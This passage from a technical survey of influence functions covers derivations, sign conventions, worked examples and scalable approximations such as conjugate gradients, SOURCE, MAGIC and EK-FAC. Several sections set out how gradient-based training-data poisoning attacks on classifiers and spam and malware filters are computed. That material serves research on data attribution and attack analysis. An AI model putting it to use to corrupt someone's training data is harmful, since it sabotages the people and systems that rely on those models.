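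Since L includes the regularisation penalty, removing a point also removes its share of the penalty. This matches retraining that averages the loss over the remaining n − 1 points and keeps the penalty's strength relative to that average. It does not match retraining the support vector machine of the previous section, where ½‖w‖² is outside the sum over points. For a model like this, we should reweight only the part of the loss that depends on the data.

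### The effect on a query

The chain rule turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on a test point:

dL(z_test, θ̂_ε)/dε = −∇θL(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇θL(z, θ̂).

Multiplying by −1/n gives the predicted change in the test loss if z is removed. For another query, such as the model's output, we replace ∇θL(z_test, θ̂) with the gradient of that quantity. The product of H⁻¹ and the query's gradient is the same for every training point, so we solve only one linear system per query.

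If the influence of z on the test loss is negative, giving z more weight would lower the loss, so z helped with this query. A positive influence means that z harmed it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) states the same rule. The signs are reversed for removal, so removing a helpful point should raise the loss.

In the three-point example from the first section, the line y = θx has θ̂ ≈ 0.786, the Hessian is 14/3, and the query is the loss on the test point (4, 2).

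| Training point | Gradient of its loss | Influence on θ̂ | Influence on the query | Predicted change in the query if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.214 | 0.046 | 0.210 | −0.070 |
| (2, 2) | −0.857 | 0.184 | 0.840 | −0.280 |
| (3, 2) | 1.071 | −0.230 | −1.050 | +0.350 |

The fitted line passes above the test point. The third training point also lies below the line, so more weight on it would tilt the line down and improve the prediction. The other two lie above the line and have the opposite effect. Refitting without the first point lowers the test loss by 0.073, close to the estimate, but refitting without the third raises it by 1.35, almost four times the estimate. The third point supplies 9/14 of the curvature in H, and the formula still includes that curvature after the point is removed.

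The influences on the query add up to zero, as they do for any query at an exact minimum, because the training-loss gradients add up to zero there. Unless all the influences are zero, some points must be helpful and others harmful, even if every training label is correct. A harmful point may simply pull the parameters in a different direction from the one that would reduce the loss on the query.

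The web tutorial *Influence Functions and the Hessian Estimation* notes that when the query is the loss on the removed training point itself, the predicted change is (1/n)∇θLᵀH⁻¹∇θL, which cannot be negative when H is positive definite. To first order, then, removing a point never lowers the loss on that point, though the model's output on it may go up or down.

### Differences in sign and scale

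Scores in different papers may have opposite signs. *RelatIF* defines influence on the test loss without the minus sign, so a positive score marks a helpful point. *Influence Functions and the Hessian Estimation* uses the same sign. Koh and Liang often report the negative of their influence, for instance when they look for the most helpful training images.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), the query is a measured behaviour of a language model rather than a loss. A positive score means that more weight on an example would increase that behaviour, and whether this is desirable depends on the behaviour. *Small edits, large models* (2026) uses a different attribution method to study how Wikipedia edits affect language models. It treats the most negative score as the most influential, then reverses the sign in a plot so that larger values mean more influence.

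*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) gives the change in test loss after removing a training point as the influence divided by n, whereas Koh and Liang give it as minus the influence divided by n. A reader who combines one paper's definition of influence with another's removal rule can therefore mistake helpful points for harmful ones, and vice versa.

An influence of −1.050 is a rate per unit of weight, and removing one point from a data set of three takes away only a third of a unit. Leaving out the factor 1/n does not change the ranking of points within a data set, but it multiplies the predicted change in loss by n.

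### Moving weight from the old version to the new one

To edit a training input, let z = (x, y) be the old version and z_δ = (x + δ, y) the new one. Koh and Liang add weight ε to z_δ and take the same weight from z, so training minimises

R(θ) + εL(z_δ, θ) − εL(z, θ).

At ε = 0 the data are unchanged. At ε = 1/n the old version has no weight left, the new version has the full weight of a training point, and the edit is complete. Differentiating the stationarity condition as before and multiplying by 1/n gives the finite-edit formula:

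change in θ̂ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇θL(z_δ, θ̂) − ∇θL(z, θ̂)].

This formula requires the gradient at two versions of the example but no derivative with respect to the input. The new version therefore does not have to be close to the old one, and can be a sentence with a different word or an image with a different label. Koh and Liang point out that this allows attacks on discrete data, but they did not test such attacks.

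Later work uses edits for other purposes. *Evaluating the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Utility Loss* (2023) estimates how randomly altering training data for privacy changes the test loss. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) builds on influence functions to remove the effect of particular features or labels, rather than whole training points, from a trained model.

If the input is continuous and δ is small, the difference between the two gradients is approximately the cross derivative times δ. Substituting this gives the small-edit formula:

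change in θ̂ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇x∇θL(z, θ̂)] δ.

This is the implicit derivative from the first section multiplied by the size of the shift. The same calculation works for shifting a numerical label instead of the input. *Task-oriented Time Series Imputation Evaluation via Generalized Representers* (2024) does this for forecasting models, whose labels are series of values, to estimate the effect of changing one value in a series.

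### Moving the third input from 3 to 4

In the first section, refitting with the third input at 4 instead of 3 changed θ̂ by −0.167, against −0.194 from the implicit derivative and hence from the small-edit formula. The gradient of the third point's loss at the old θ̂ rises from 1.071 to 4.571, a difference of 3.5, so the finite-edit formula gives

−(1/3) × (3/14) × 3.5 = −0.25.

The formula that requires a small shift is the more accurate one here, because two of its errors partly cancel.

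The edit also increases the Hessian from 14/3 to 7. With greater curvature, the same difference in gradient moves the parameters less. Both formulas miss this effect because they use the old Hessian. The finite-edit formula uses the exact difference in gradient, and replacing its Hessian with the new one gives −0.167, the result of refitting. The small-edit formula estimates the difference as 2.71 instead of 3.5, which in this example happens to offset part of the error from using the old Hessian. Both estimates approach the true change as the shift gets smaller.

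Koh and Liang write that the approximation in the finite-edit formula "holds for arbitrary δ", meaning that weight can move gradually from one version of the data to another even when the data themselves cannot change gradually. But the formula uses only the rate at the start of this path. In the example, the rate at which θ̂ changes shrinks in magnitude from −0.75 to −0.33 as ε goes from 0 to 1/3, so multiplying the starting rate by the full distance overestimates the change.

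If a larger edit moves the third input from 3 to 10, refitting changes θ̂ by −0.55. The finite-edit formula gives −4.11, which would turn a rising line into a steeply falling one. The small-edit formula gives −1.36, which would also give the line the wrong slope. The finite-edit formula applies to any edit, but its accuracy depends on how much the edit changes the gradient and the curvature.

The effect of changing a label can be much easier to predict. In least squares, the curvature depends only on the inputs, and the gradient is linear in the label. If we change the third label from 2 to 3, both formulas give +0.214, exactly as refitting does. The size of an edit alone therefore doesn't reliably predict the size of the error.

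### Two slips in the printed formulas

The preprint of Koh and Liang's paper is inconsistent with these formulas in two places. The first is just after equation (3), which gives the correct derivative for moving weight from z to z_δ. The linear approximation below it multiplies this derivative by −1/n, but the factor should be +1/n because completing the edit requires ε = 1/n. The minus sign belongs to the removal formula, where ε is negative. In the example, the printed formula would predict that moving the third input from 3 to 4 raises θ̂ by 0.25. The small-edit estimate later in the same section of the paper has the correct sign.

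*Influence Functions and the Hessian Estimation* corrects the sign in its version of the approximation but leaves out the old θ̂ on the left-hand side, so the formula as written equates the new parameters with the change in the parameters.

The other slip is a missing factor of 1/n in equation (5), which gives the gradient of the test loss with respect to an edit of a training input. The factor is needed because the equation is defined for a complete replacement of the old point. Section 3 of the paper, on efficient computation, includes it. For the third input in the example, the correct gradient is −0.886, but equation (5) gives −2.66, which is n = 3 times the correct value. The tutorial also omits the factor from the equation but restores it in the estimate of the loss change.

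The missing factor does not alter the direction in which an attacker should change a training image. Koh and Liang's attack is unaffected because it uses only the sign of each component of the gradient and a separate step size. But anyone who uses the equation to predict how much the loss will change will overestimate the change by a factor of n.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression shows more clearly which properties of a training point give it influence. With labels −1 and +1, the model assigns label y the probability σ(yθᵀx), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The loss is log(1 + exp(−yθᵀx)), and its gradient is −σ(−yθᵀx)yx. Leaving regularisation aside, the Hessian is

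H = (1/n) Σ σ(θ̂ᵀx_i) σ(−θ̂ᵀx_i) x_i x_iᵀ,

and the influence of a training point (x, y) on the test loss is

−y_test y · σ(−y_test θ̂ᵀx_test) · σ(−yθ̂ᵀx) · x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x.

The factor σ(−yθ̂ᵀx) is the training point's residual, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. A point whose correct label has probability 0.99 has a residual of 0.01. If that probability is only 0.1, the residual is 0.9 and, other things equal, the influence is 90 times as large. Koh and Liang conclude that outliers can dominate the parameters. The test point's residual, σ(−y_test θ̂ᵀx_test), is the same for every training point, so it scales all their influences on that test point without changing their order. If the model already gives the test point's correct label a probability near 1, a small change in the parameters barely changes the test loss.

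The last factor compares the two inputs through the inverse Hessian. Each training point contributes most to the Hessian H when the model gives both labels a probability of ½, and hardly at all when the model is nearly certain. If the data vary little in some direction, H is small in that direction, and the other points offer little of what Koh and Liang call "resistance" to moving the parameters that way. *Steering by Influence* (2026) gives a similar interpretation for language models, in which a score is large if extra weight on an example strengthens a target concept while requiring little change in the model's existing behaviour.

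The inverse Hessian can also change the sign of an influence. Suppose two pixels are usually bright together, and the Hessian has 0.2 on the diagonal and 0.15 off it. A training image x = (0.5, 1) and a test image (1, 0) both have label +1. Their inner product is 0.5, which suggests that the training image should help. But H⁻¹x is (−2.9, 7.1), so giving the training image more weight raises the second pixel's parameter and lowers the first's. This improves the fit to the training image while partly offsetting the effect on images where both pixels are bright. Only the first pixel is bright in the test image, so its predicted probability of label +1 falls.

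Flipping a training label from y to −y also gives a simple finite-edit formula. The residuals under the two labels add up to one, so the two gradients differ by yx, and the predicted change in θ̂ is −(1/n)H⁻¹yx. This prediction does not depend on how well the model fitted the point before the flip. The logistic Hessian does not depend on the labels, but unlike the least-squares Hessian it changes with θ, so the estimate is no longer exact.

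### Inner products on handwritten digits

A common way to find the training examples behind a prediction is to look for the test input's nearest neighbours. If all inputs have the same norm, these are the points with the largest inner product x · x_test. Koh and Liang compared this approach with influence functions on handwritten digits from MNIST, using logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s. For an arbitrary test image of a 7, they computed the influence of each training image and plotted it against the values from versions of the formula with terms left out.

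Without the training residual, many images with almost no influence received large scores. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 in the training set appeared helpful and every 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative, so the inner products aren't either, and only the labels can determine the sign. With the inverse Hessian, many of the harmful training images were 7s. Koh and Liang show one that is very different from the test image under the model. Including it in the training set makes the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7. Leaving out both terms gives a scaled inner product, which differed greatly from the full influence.

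Koh and Liang report similar trends for other test images. The plots compare the shortened formulas with the full formula, so they show that the omitted terms matter on these data, but checking the accuracy of the full formula requires retraining the model.

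## Do the two derivations give the same derivative?

Koh and Liang call their attack on training images "mathematically equivalent", for continuous data, to the gradient-based attacks of Biggio and colleagues and of Mei and Zhu. Those earlier papers derived their attacks directly from the KKT conditions, without mentioning influence. The equivalence is easy to prove for smooth losses. For the support vector machine, the two methods agree only if we first smooth the hinge loss.

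### Smooth losses

Koh and Liang's edit has two variables, the shift δ in the training input and the weight ε moved from the old version z to the new version z_δ. The trained parameters satisfy

∇θR(θ) + ε[∇θL(z_δ, θ) − ∇θL(z, θ)] = 0.

At ε = 1/n this is the stationarity condition for the edited data, the same equation that the KKT route differentiates. At δ = 0 the bracket is zero, so θ̂ solves the equation for every ε. Differentiating with respect to δ at that point gives

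H · dθ̂/dδ + ε∇x∇θL(z, θ̂) = 0,

and setting ε = 1/n gives the implicit derivative exactly.

The finite-edit formula is approximate because it ignores the change in curvature. For a small shift δ, this change and the change in the gradient are both proportional to δ, so the error is proportional to δ² and does not affect the derivative. In the three-point example, when the third input moves by 0.1, the formula gives a change in θ̂ of −0.199 per unit of shift and refitting gives −0.191. For a shift of 0.01, they give −0.1944 and −0.1936, and the derivative, −0.1939, lies between them.

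Muñoz-González and colleagues reach the same formula from the other side. They start from the KKT conditions and present the attacks of all three groups as uses of one method. If V is the validation loss and x_c the attack point, their gradient in the notation used here is

dV/dx_c = ∂V/∂x_c − ∇θVᵀ H⁻¹ ∇x∇θR.

Only one of the n terms in R depends on x_c, so the last factor is 1/n times the cross derivative. The second term is therefore the query formula. The first term is zero if the training data affect predictions only through θ. Muñoz-González and colleagues keep the first term for kernel machines, where the attack point can appear in the classifier as a support vector.

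Mei and Zhu's attack on logistic regression also fits this pattern, because the matrix they invert is the Hessian of the learner's objective. However, their published equations cover only the weights, which amounts to holding the bias fixed.

### The raw hinge loss

We can write the support vector machine's objective without constraints as ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − s_i), where s_i = y_i f(x_i). The hinge loss is linear on both sides of its corner at s = 1, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, and the Hessian comes only from the penalty ½‖w‖². The Hessian is the identity matrix for w and zero for the bias, so it is singular, but we can still solve the equations for w separately.

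For an attack point that is an error support vector, the raw-hinge formula gives

dw/dx_c = C y_c I.

This is the change in the attack point's term in w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, with all multipliers held fixed. In the four-point example, C = 0.5 and y_c = −1, so the formula predicts that moving the attack point to the right changes w₁ at a rate of −0.5. The true rate is 0, because the multipliers of the two margin support vectors increase and offset the change. When the attack point moves up, the multipliers do not offset the change, so the predicted rate of −0.5 for w₂ is correct.

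The KKT system of Biggio and colleagues includes this compensation. Every margin support vector has to stay on the edge of the strip, so dw·x_i + db = 0 for each of them. Subtracting the equations for two margin support vectors shows that dw must be perpendicular to the line joining them. The balance condition also ensures that changes in the multipliers can only add multiples of such differences to w. With a linear kernel, the solution is therefore

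dw/dx_c = C y_c P,

where P is the matrix that removes every component along the lines joining margin support vectors. In the example there is one such line, and it is horizontal.

Starting from the KKT conditions does not guarantee this result. Mei and Zhu start from them in their attack on support vector machines, but they hold the multipliers fixed when they differentiate. For an error support vector they get α_i y_i = C y_i, which is the raw-hinge answer. The error does limited harm to their attack, which aims to bring w close to a chosen target. The true gradient for an error support vector is the projection of theirs, and the angle between a vector and its projection is never more than 90 degrees. To first order, moving such a point along their gradient may have no effect on w, but it cannot take w further from the target.

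### Smoothing the corner

To deal with the corner, Koh and Liang replace the hinge with

SmoothHinge(s, t) = t · log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

which approaches the hinge as t goes to zero. Its second derivative is σ(u)σ(−u)/t, where u = (1 − s)/t. At the corner this equals 1/(4t), which is 2.5 for t = 0.1 and 250 for t = 0.001. Away from the corner it quickly falls to almost nothing. Margin support vectors lie at the corner, so for small t they supply nearly all the curvature that the loss adds to the Hessian.

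Leaving the bias aside, the Hessian becomes

H_t = I + Σ k_i x_i x_iᵀ,

where the sum runs over the margin support vectors and each k_i grows like 1/t. Any change in w that would move a margin support vector off the edge now meets a very steep slope, so the inverse Hessian shrinks toward zero in those directions. Let X_s be the matrix whose rows are the margin support vectors, and suppose that these rows are linearly independent. The limit is then

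H_t⁻¹ → I − X_sᵀ(X_sX_sᵀ)⁻¹X_s.

We get the same matrix if we solve Biggio and colleagues' system without the bias b and substitute the multipliers into w. With the bias, a change in b can offset a change in w·x_i, and the limit for w is the matrix P.

The following rates for the four-point example show how quickly the formulas converge.

| Formula | Change in w₁ as the attack point moves right | Change in w₂ as it moves up |
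|---|---|---|
| Raw hinge | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| SmoothHinge, t = 0.1 | −0.142 | −0.465 |
| SmoothHinge, t = 0.01 | −0.019 | −0.500 |
| SmoothHinge, t = 0.001 | −0.002 | −0.500 |
| KKT system | 0 | −0.5 |

These values are calculated from the weights of the original support vector machine, as in Koh and Liang, rather than from weights retrained with the smoothed loss. This choice does not affect the limit for an error support vector, because that limit does not depend on the exact sizes of the k_i, but it can affect the limit for a point on the margin. The slope of SmoothHinge at the corner is always −½, so the formula in effect uses C/2 as the multiplier of every margin support vector. Moving the margin support vector at (1, 0) upward raises w₂ at a rate of 0.375, the value of its multiplier, but the formula gives 0.25. Retraining with the smoothed loss removes this error, because the point then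 lies slightly off the corner, where the slope matches its multiplier.

If the multiplier happens to be C/2, as in the example with two points at −1 and +1, the original weights are good enough. Biggio and colleagues' printed equation gives the wrong rates for this example, but as t shrinks, the smoothed formula gives the correct rate of −0.5 for both the weight and the bias. The smoothed formula therefore agrees with the complete KKT derivative, including the term that Biggio and colleagues omit.

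Using the original weights also limits how small t can usefully be, because a solver places margin support vectors only approximately at the corner. If s is off by 0.01 and t is 0.001, the curvature at s is about 0.05 instead of 250, and the formula behaves almost as it does with the raw hinge.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Leave-One-Out for High-Dimensional Non-Differentiable Learning Problems*, prove the same kind of limit for removing a point. They smooth the loss by averaging it over a small window, estimate the effect of the removal, and let the window shrink. Their theorem requires a unique minimiser and linearly independent inputs at the corner. It also requires the slope assigned to each corner point to lie strictly between the slopes on either side. For the hinge, this means 0 < α_i < C, which excludes the points where the KKT derivative has a kink.

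Another theorem covers an unpenalized bias, but its formula for the support vector machine still inverts X_sX_sᵀ, which is Biggio and colleagues' Q_ss without the labels. This matrix is singular in the four-point example. The limit still exists there, as the table suggests, so requiring the matrix to be invertible is stricter than necessary.

### The test against retraining

Koh and Liang tested the smoothed hinge on a linear support vector machine that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. The training objective was 0.005‖w‖² plus the average hinge loss, with no bias term. For a randomly chosen test image that the classifier got wrong, they removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn, retrained, and compared the change in the test loss with the predicted change.

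With the derivatives at the corner set to zero, the raw-hinge formula overestimated the changes considerably. Koh and Liang explain that the second derivative contains no information about how close a support vector is to the corner, so the formula treats the loss as a straight line that continues indefinitely. With SmoothHinge at t = 0.001, the predictions closely matched the changes in the original hinge loss, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation was still 0.91 at t = 0.1. They report a similar trend for other test images.

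The derivative can be inaccurate at t = 0.1 despite the high correlation, because multiplying all the predictions by the same positive factor would leave the correlation unchanged. In the four-point example, more than a quarter of the raw hinge's error in w₁ remains at this value of t. The experiment tested removals, whereas the claim of equivalence concerns small changes to a training input. The results support using the smoothed Hessian, which both calculations share, but do not test the cross derivative.

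### What still differs

Biggio and colleagues solve for the multipliers and the bias, while Koh and Liang solve for the model's parameters. With an RBF kernel, the weight vector w has infinitely many dimensions and can't be written out, but the multipliers remain a finite list. The choice does not affect the answer when the loss and the penalty are twice differentiable. Wang and colleagues prove that, in this case, estimating the effect of removing training data through the parameters gives the same result as estimating it through the dual problem, which has one variable per training point. The proof uses the fact that the Hessians of a function and its dual counterpart are inverses of each other at corresponding points. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, offer a related alternative for models that stay close to a linear approximation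 throughout training.

The attacks also begin differently, since Biggio and colleagues add a point to the training set and Koh and Liang alter an existing one. Once the added point is in the data, the derivative with respect to its position is the same, with H and n including the new point. This derivative does not cover the effect of the insertion itself, which Biggio and colleagues handle by incremental training. One could also estimate that effect by raising the new point's weight from zero to that of the other points.

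Even with identical gradients, the two attacks would follow different paths, because Biggio and colleagues rescale the gradient while Koh and Liang keep only the signs of its components. For a gradient of (0.1, 0.5), Biggio and colleagues' attack moves the point five times as far in the second coordinate as in the first, while Koh and Liang's moves it equally far in both.

Koh and Liang's approach also covers discrete edits, because it differentiates with respect to a weight. We can differentiate the KKT conditions with respect to a weight too. In a support vector machine, a training point's weight is C_i, the upper limit on its multiplier. Raising this limit for an error support vector raises its multiplier by the same amount, and the other multipliers change as they do in Cauwenberghs and Poggio's incremental training.

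For a margin support vector, however, a small change in C_i has no effect, because the multiplier is below the limit. The point's influence is therefore zero, even though removing it may change the classifier a great deal. For example, a machine without a bias, trained with C = 2 on a single point at x = 1 with label +1, has w = 1 and α = 1. Changing C slightly leaves w at 1, but deleting the point reduces w to 0. The smoothed formula at t = 0.001 predicts a fall of only 0.002. Wang and colleagues avoid this failure with a Newton step that uses the Hessian of the remaining data, so the deleted point no longer holds w in place. In this example, the Newton step predicts the fall to 0 exactly.

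## What does the derivative cost to compute, and how is the cost reduced?

Both versions of the derivative require solving a linear system, but the systems grow differently. Koh and Liang's system has one unknown for each of the p parameters. Solving it directly means adding up the p × p Hessians of the n training examples and inverting the sum. Koh and Liang report that this takes O(np² + p³) operations, ignoring constant factors.

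Logistic regression on the ten digits of MNIST has 7,840 weights, one for each pair of pixel and class. With 55,000 training images, forming H takes roughly 3.4 trillion multiplications, and inverting it takes about half a trillion more. H has 61 million entries and takes up about 0.5 GB in double precision, which fits in a laptop's memory. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries and would take up 4 exabytes even in single precision.

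The system for the support vector machine has one unknown per margin support vector, plus one for the bias. With 100 margin support vectors, the matrix takes about 80 kilobytes, regardless of how many coordinates the inputs have. More coordinates only make the kernel values slower to compute. However, the number of margin support vectors can grow with the training set, and the time needed to solve the system directly grows with the cube of that number.

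### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

The query formula needs only the product of H⁻¹ with one vector v, which is the solution u of Hu = v. Some solvers can find u without access to the entries of H, as long as they can multiply H by any vector. Such a product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v:

Hv = lim (∇R(θ̂ + hv) − ∇R(θ̂)) / h as h → 0.

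Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to compute this limit exactly in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, which is typically O(p) for one training point and therefore O(np) for the whole training set.

In least squares, the Hessian of one point's loss is xxᵀ. Forming this matrix takes p² multiplications, but computing xxᵀv as x times the number x·v takes only 2p. With 7,840 parameters, that is 15,680 multiplications instead of 61 million. Similarly, we can avoid forming the cross derivative, a matrix with p rows, by differentiating the single number ∇θL·u with respect to the input.

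### Conjugate gradients

Solving Hu = v is the same as minimising ½uᵀHu − vᵀu, whose gradient is Hu − v. The conjugate gradient method minimises this function along one direction at a time, choosing each direction so that progress along it does not undo earlier progress. Each iteration needs one product with H, which takes O(np) time. Without rounding errors, the method finds the exact solution in at most p iterations, but running all p would take O(np²) time, as much as forming H. The method saves time only if we can stop early, and Koh and Liang note that far fewer iterations usually give a good approximation.

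How early we can stop depends on how much the curvature varies between directions. If the curvature is 100 in the steepest direction and 0.001 in the flattest, the ratio is 100,000 and convergence may be slow. Damping, which means adding a positive multiple of the identity matrix to H, reduces this ratio. Adding 0.1 to every curvature lowers the ratio to about 1,000. But damping also changes the solution. In the flattest direction, the inverse curvature falls from 1,000 to 9.9, which shrinks the estimated parameter change by 99%.

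### Sampling one training point at a time

Each conjugate gradient iteration goes through all n training points. Koh and Liang also use a method by Agarwal and colleagues that looks at only one point per iteration. It is based on the series

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …,

whose partial sums, multiplied by v, follow the recursion u_j = v + (I − H)u_{j−1}, starting from u_0 = v.

With one parameter, H is a number. For H = 0.5 and v = 1, the recursion gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards the correct value, 1/0.5 = 2. For H = 3 it gives 1, −1, 3, −5, moving further from the correct value of 1/3 at each step. Dividing the loss by 4 fixes this without moving the minimum. H is then 0.75, the recursion gives 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and so on towards 4/3, and dividing that limit by 4 gives 1/3. Koh and Liang assume the loss is scaled so that no single point's Hessian has an eigenvalue above 1.

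At each iteration, the method replaces H with the Hessian of the loss on one randomly chosen training point. These Hessians average to H and the draws are independent, so the expected value of u_j is the same as with the full Hessian. A single run is noisy, so Koh and Liang average r runs of t iterations each. One iteration takes O(p) time, and the whole estimate takes O(rtp).

On the MNIST model, they used r = 10 and t = 5,000. This took 50,000 single-point products, fewer than the 55,000 in one conjugate gradient iteration, and the estimates were still accurate. Even a single run of 5,000 iterations identified the most influential points, but the results were noisier.

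The recursion converges slowly in flat directions. After 5,000 iterations, the expected error is 0.7% in a direction where the scaled curvature is 0.001, but 61% where it is 0.0001. Scaling down the loss reduces every curvature, so a model with a few very steep directions needs many more iterations for its flat ones.

### Why an attack costs more than an explanation

Explaining one prediction requires solving only one linear system, for u = H⁻¹∇θL(z_test, θ̂), because the same u can be used for every training point. Computing all n training gradients and their inner products with u takes O(np) time, for a total of O(np + rtp). Solving for H⁻¹∇θL(z_i, θ̂) for each training point instead would require solving 55,000 systems on MNIST. This makes sense only for finding how one training point affects many predictions.

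An attacker also needs only one solution per gradient, but retraining the model after each move of the poisoning point changes the Hessian, so every step needs both a training run and a new solution. Muñoz-González and colleagues optimise multiple poisoning points one at a time, so ten points that took a hundred steps each would require a thousand training runs and a thousand solutions.

### Differentiating the training steps

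Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid both the linear system and the full training run by differentiating the gradient descent updates. They train for T steps, θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇θR(θ_t), where η is the learning rate. They then go through the steps in reverse, updating a vector a that starts as the gradient of the validation loss at θ_T. At each step they add −η(∇x∇θR)ᵀa to the gradient for the poisoning point and replace a with a − ηHa. Both updates need only matrix-vector products of the kind described above.

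This procedure is closely related to the implicit derivative. If the Hessian and the cross derivative stay constant during training, the backward steps replace H⁻¹ with

η[I + (I − ηH) + … + (I − ηH)^{T−1}].

For H = 0.5 and η = 1, these are again the sums 1, 1.5, 1.75. The result gets closer to the implicit derivative as the training run gets longer.

The backward steps require the parameters from every stage of training. For a billion parameters and a thousand steps, storing them in single precision would take 4 terabytes. Back-gradient optimisation, which Muñoz-González and colleagues take from Domke and from Maclaurin and colleagues, avoids this storage by running the updates in reverse to recover the parameters. Undoing a gradient step exactly requires the gradient at the earlier parameters, which are not yet available. The printed algorithm uses the gradient at the later parameters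 instead, so the reversal is only approximate. On a quadratic loss with ηH = 0.1, a forward step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.9 and a backward step multiplies it by 1.1. After 60 steps forward and 60 back, the distance is only 55% of its original value.

The computation needed for each derivative grows in proportion to the number of training steps, T. Muñoz-González and colleagues used 200 steps for a small neural network, 100 for logistic regression and 80 for Adaline, a linear classifier trained on squared error, in their attacks on spam and malware filters. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, 60 were enough. On the spam data, attackers who controlled 15% of the training set raised the error to as much as 30% for the linear classifiers and 25% for the neural network. The method also ran on a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, but ten poisoning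 points had no significant effect on it.

### From every step to a few checkpoints

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, present a method called SOURCE, which needs only a handful of saved models, or checkpoints. In their experiments they use six. They divide training into segments and treat the distributions of gradients and Hessians as constant within each one, so that a formula can replace the sum over steps. In a direction with constant curvature h, for example, K steps at learning rate η give

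(1 − (1 − ηh)^K) / h

in place of 1/h. With η = 0.1 and K = 100, this is almost exactly 1 for a curvature of 1, the same as the inverse. For a curvature of 0.001 it is 9.95, where the inverse is 1,000 and damping by 0.1 gave 9.9. In flat directions, then, a short training run has much the same effect as damping, because the parameters do not have time to move far.

SOURCE also applies to models that have not converged and to training in several stages, where the effect of a training point depends on when it was used. Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE predicted the effect of retraining better than the methods they compared it with. However, it requires checkpoints from the original training run, and the derivative is not exact because gradients and Hessians change within a segment.

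*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative for a given training run. It uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that works for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps. REPLAY saves a few checkpoints and, whenever it needs the parameters in between, repeats the training steps from the last checkpoint before them (*GUILD*, 2026). In a simple version of this idea, a run of 10,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps would need memory for about 200 sets of parameters at a time instead of 10,000. Because the repeated steps run forward, this method avoids the error of approximately reversing the training steps.

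According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), REPLAY takes about as much compute as training. One run gives the derivative of one query with respect to the weight of every training point, and these derivatives can be used to predict that query for any subset of the data. A retrained model can be used to evaluate every query, but only for one altered data set. MAGIC is therefore efficient for a few queries and many possible changes to the data, but a thousand queries would take about as much compute as a thousand training runs.

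To test MAGIC's predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom retrained the model on many random subsets of the data and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual results, called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). When each subset left out a random 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. On the language model Gemma-2B, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance.

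Those tests fixed the initial parameters and the order of the data. MAGIC also needs smooth training, and Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures are not smooth, though one can often modify them. Long runs can also cause overflow, because the backward pass multiplies by one matrix per step. Growth by a factor of 1.1 per step exceeds the range of single precision within a thousand steps. In *MathaMAGICal*, the derivative through a full run overflowed on a model with 86 million parameters. Limiting the size of the gradients prevented the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22. Over windows of 100 steps on a model with 152 million parameters, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99.

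### Kronecker-factored curvature

We can also replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to store and invert. For neural networks, researchers usually start with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature of the model's outputs as functions of the parameters. It has no negative eigenvalues, so any amount of damping makes it invertible.

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) then compresses this matrix, as *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) explains. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Within a linear layer, the gradient is a product of the input activations a and the loss gradients δ at the layer's outputs. K-FAC averages aaᵀ and δδᵀ separately and uses the Kronecker product of the two averages (the matrix of all products of their entries) as the layer's curvature.

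One layer of GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, which gives it about 2.4 million weights. Its full curvature matrix would take 22 terabytes in single precision, but the two Kronecker factors take 40 megabytes. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so only the two factors have to be stored and inverted.

Averaging separately is accurate only if the sizes of a and δ are unrelated. For a layer with a single weight and two examples, one with a = δ = 2 and the other with a = δ = 0, the average of a²δ² is 8, but the product of the separate averages is 4. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the mean squared gradient along each one, which gives 8 here. It still ignores interactions between layers and cannot correct eigenvectors that point in the wrong directions. Sun and Valaee cite work by Grosse and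 colleagues that used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. SOURCE uses EK-FAC for the curvature within each segment.

The training gradients then require more computation or storage than solving the linear system. Every query needs the gradients of all the training examples, which must be either recomputed or stored. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that EK-FAC took 20 hours to answer 487 queries over about 233,000 training examples on GPT-2 small because it recomputed these gradients. Storing them is also difficult for large models. Heo and colleagues put the gradient of one example at 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters, so a million examples would take 16 petabytes.

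### Compressing the stored gradients

Choe and colleagues' method, LoGRA, shrinks each layer's gradient matrix by multiplying it by a random matrix on each side. For the GPT-2 layer above, this can reduce a 3,072 × 768 gradient to 384 × 96, or 36,864 numbers. Li and colleagues found that loading these reduced gradients from disk still took 96% of the time spent on a set of queries.

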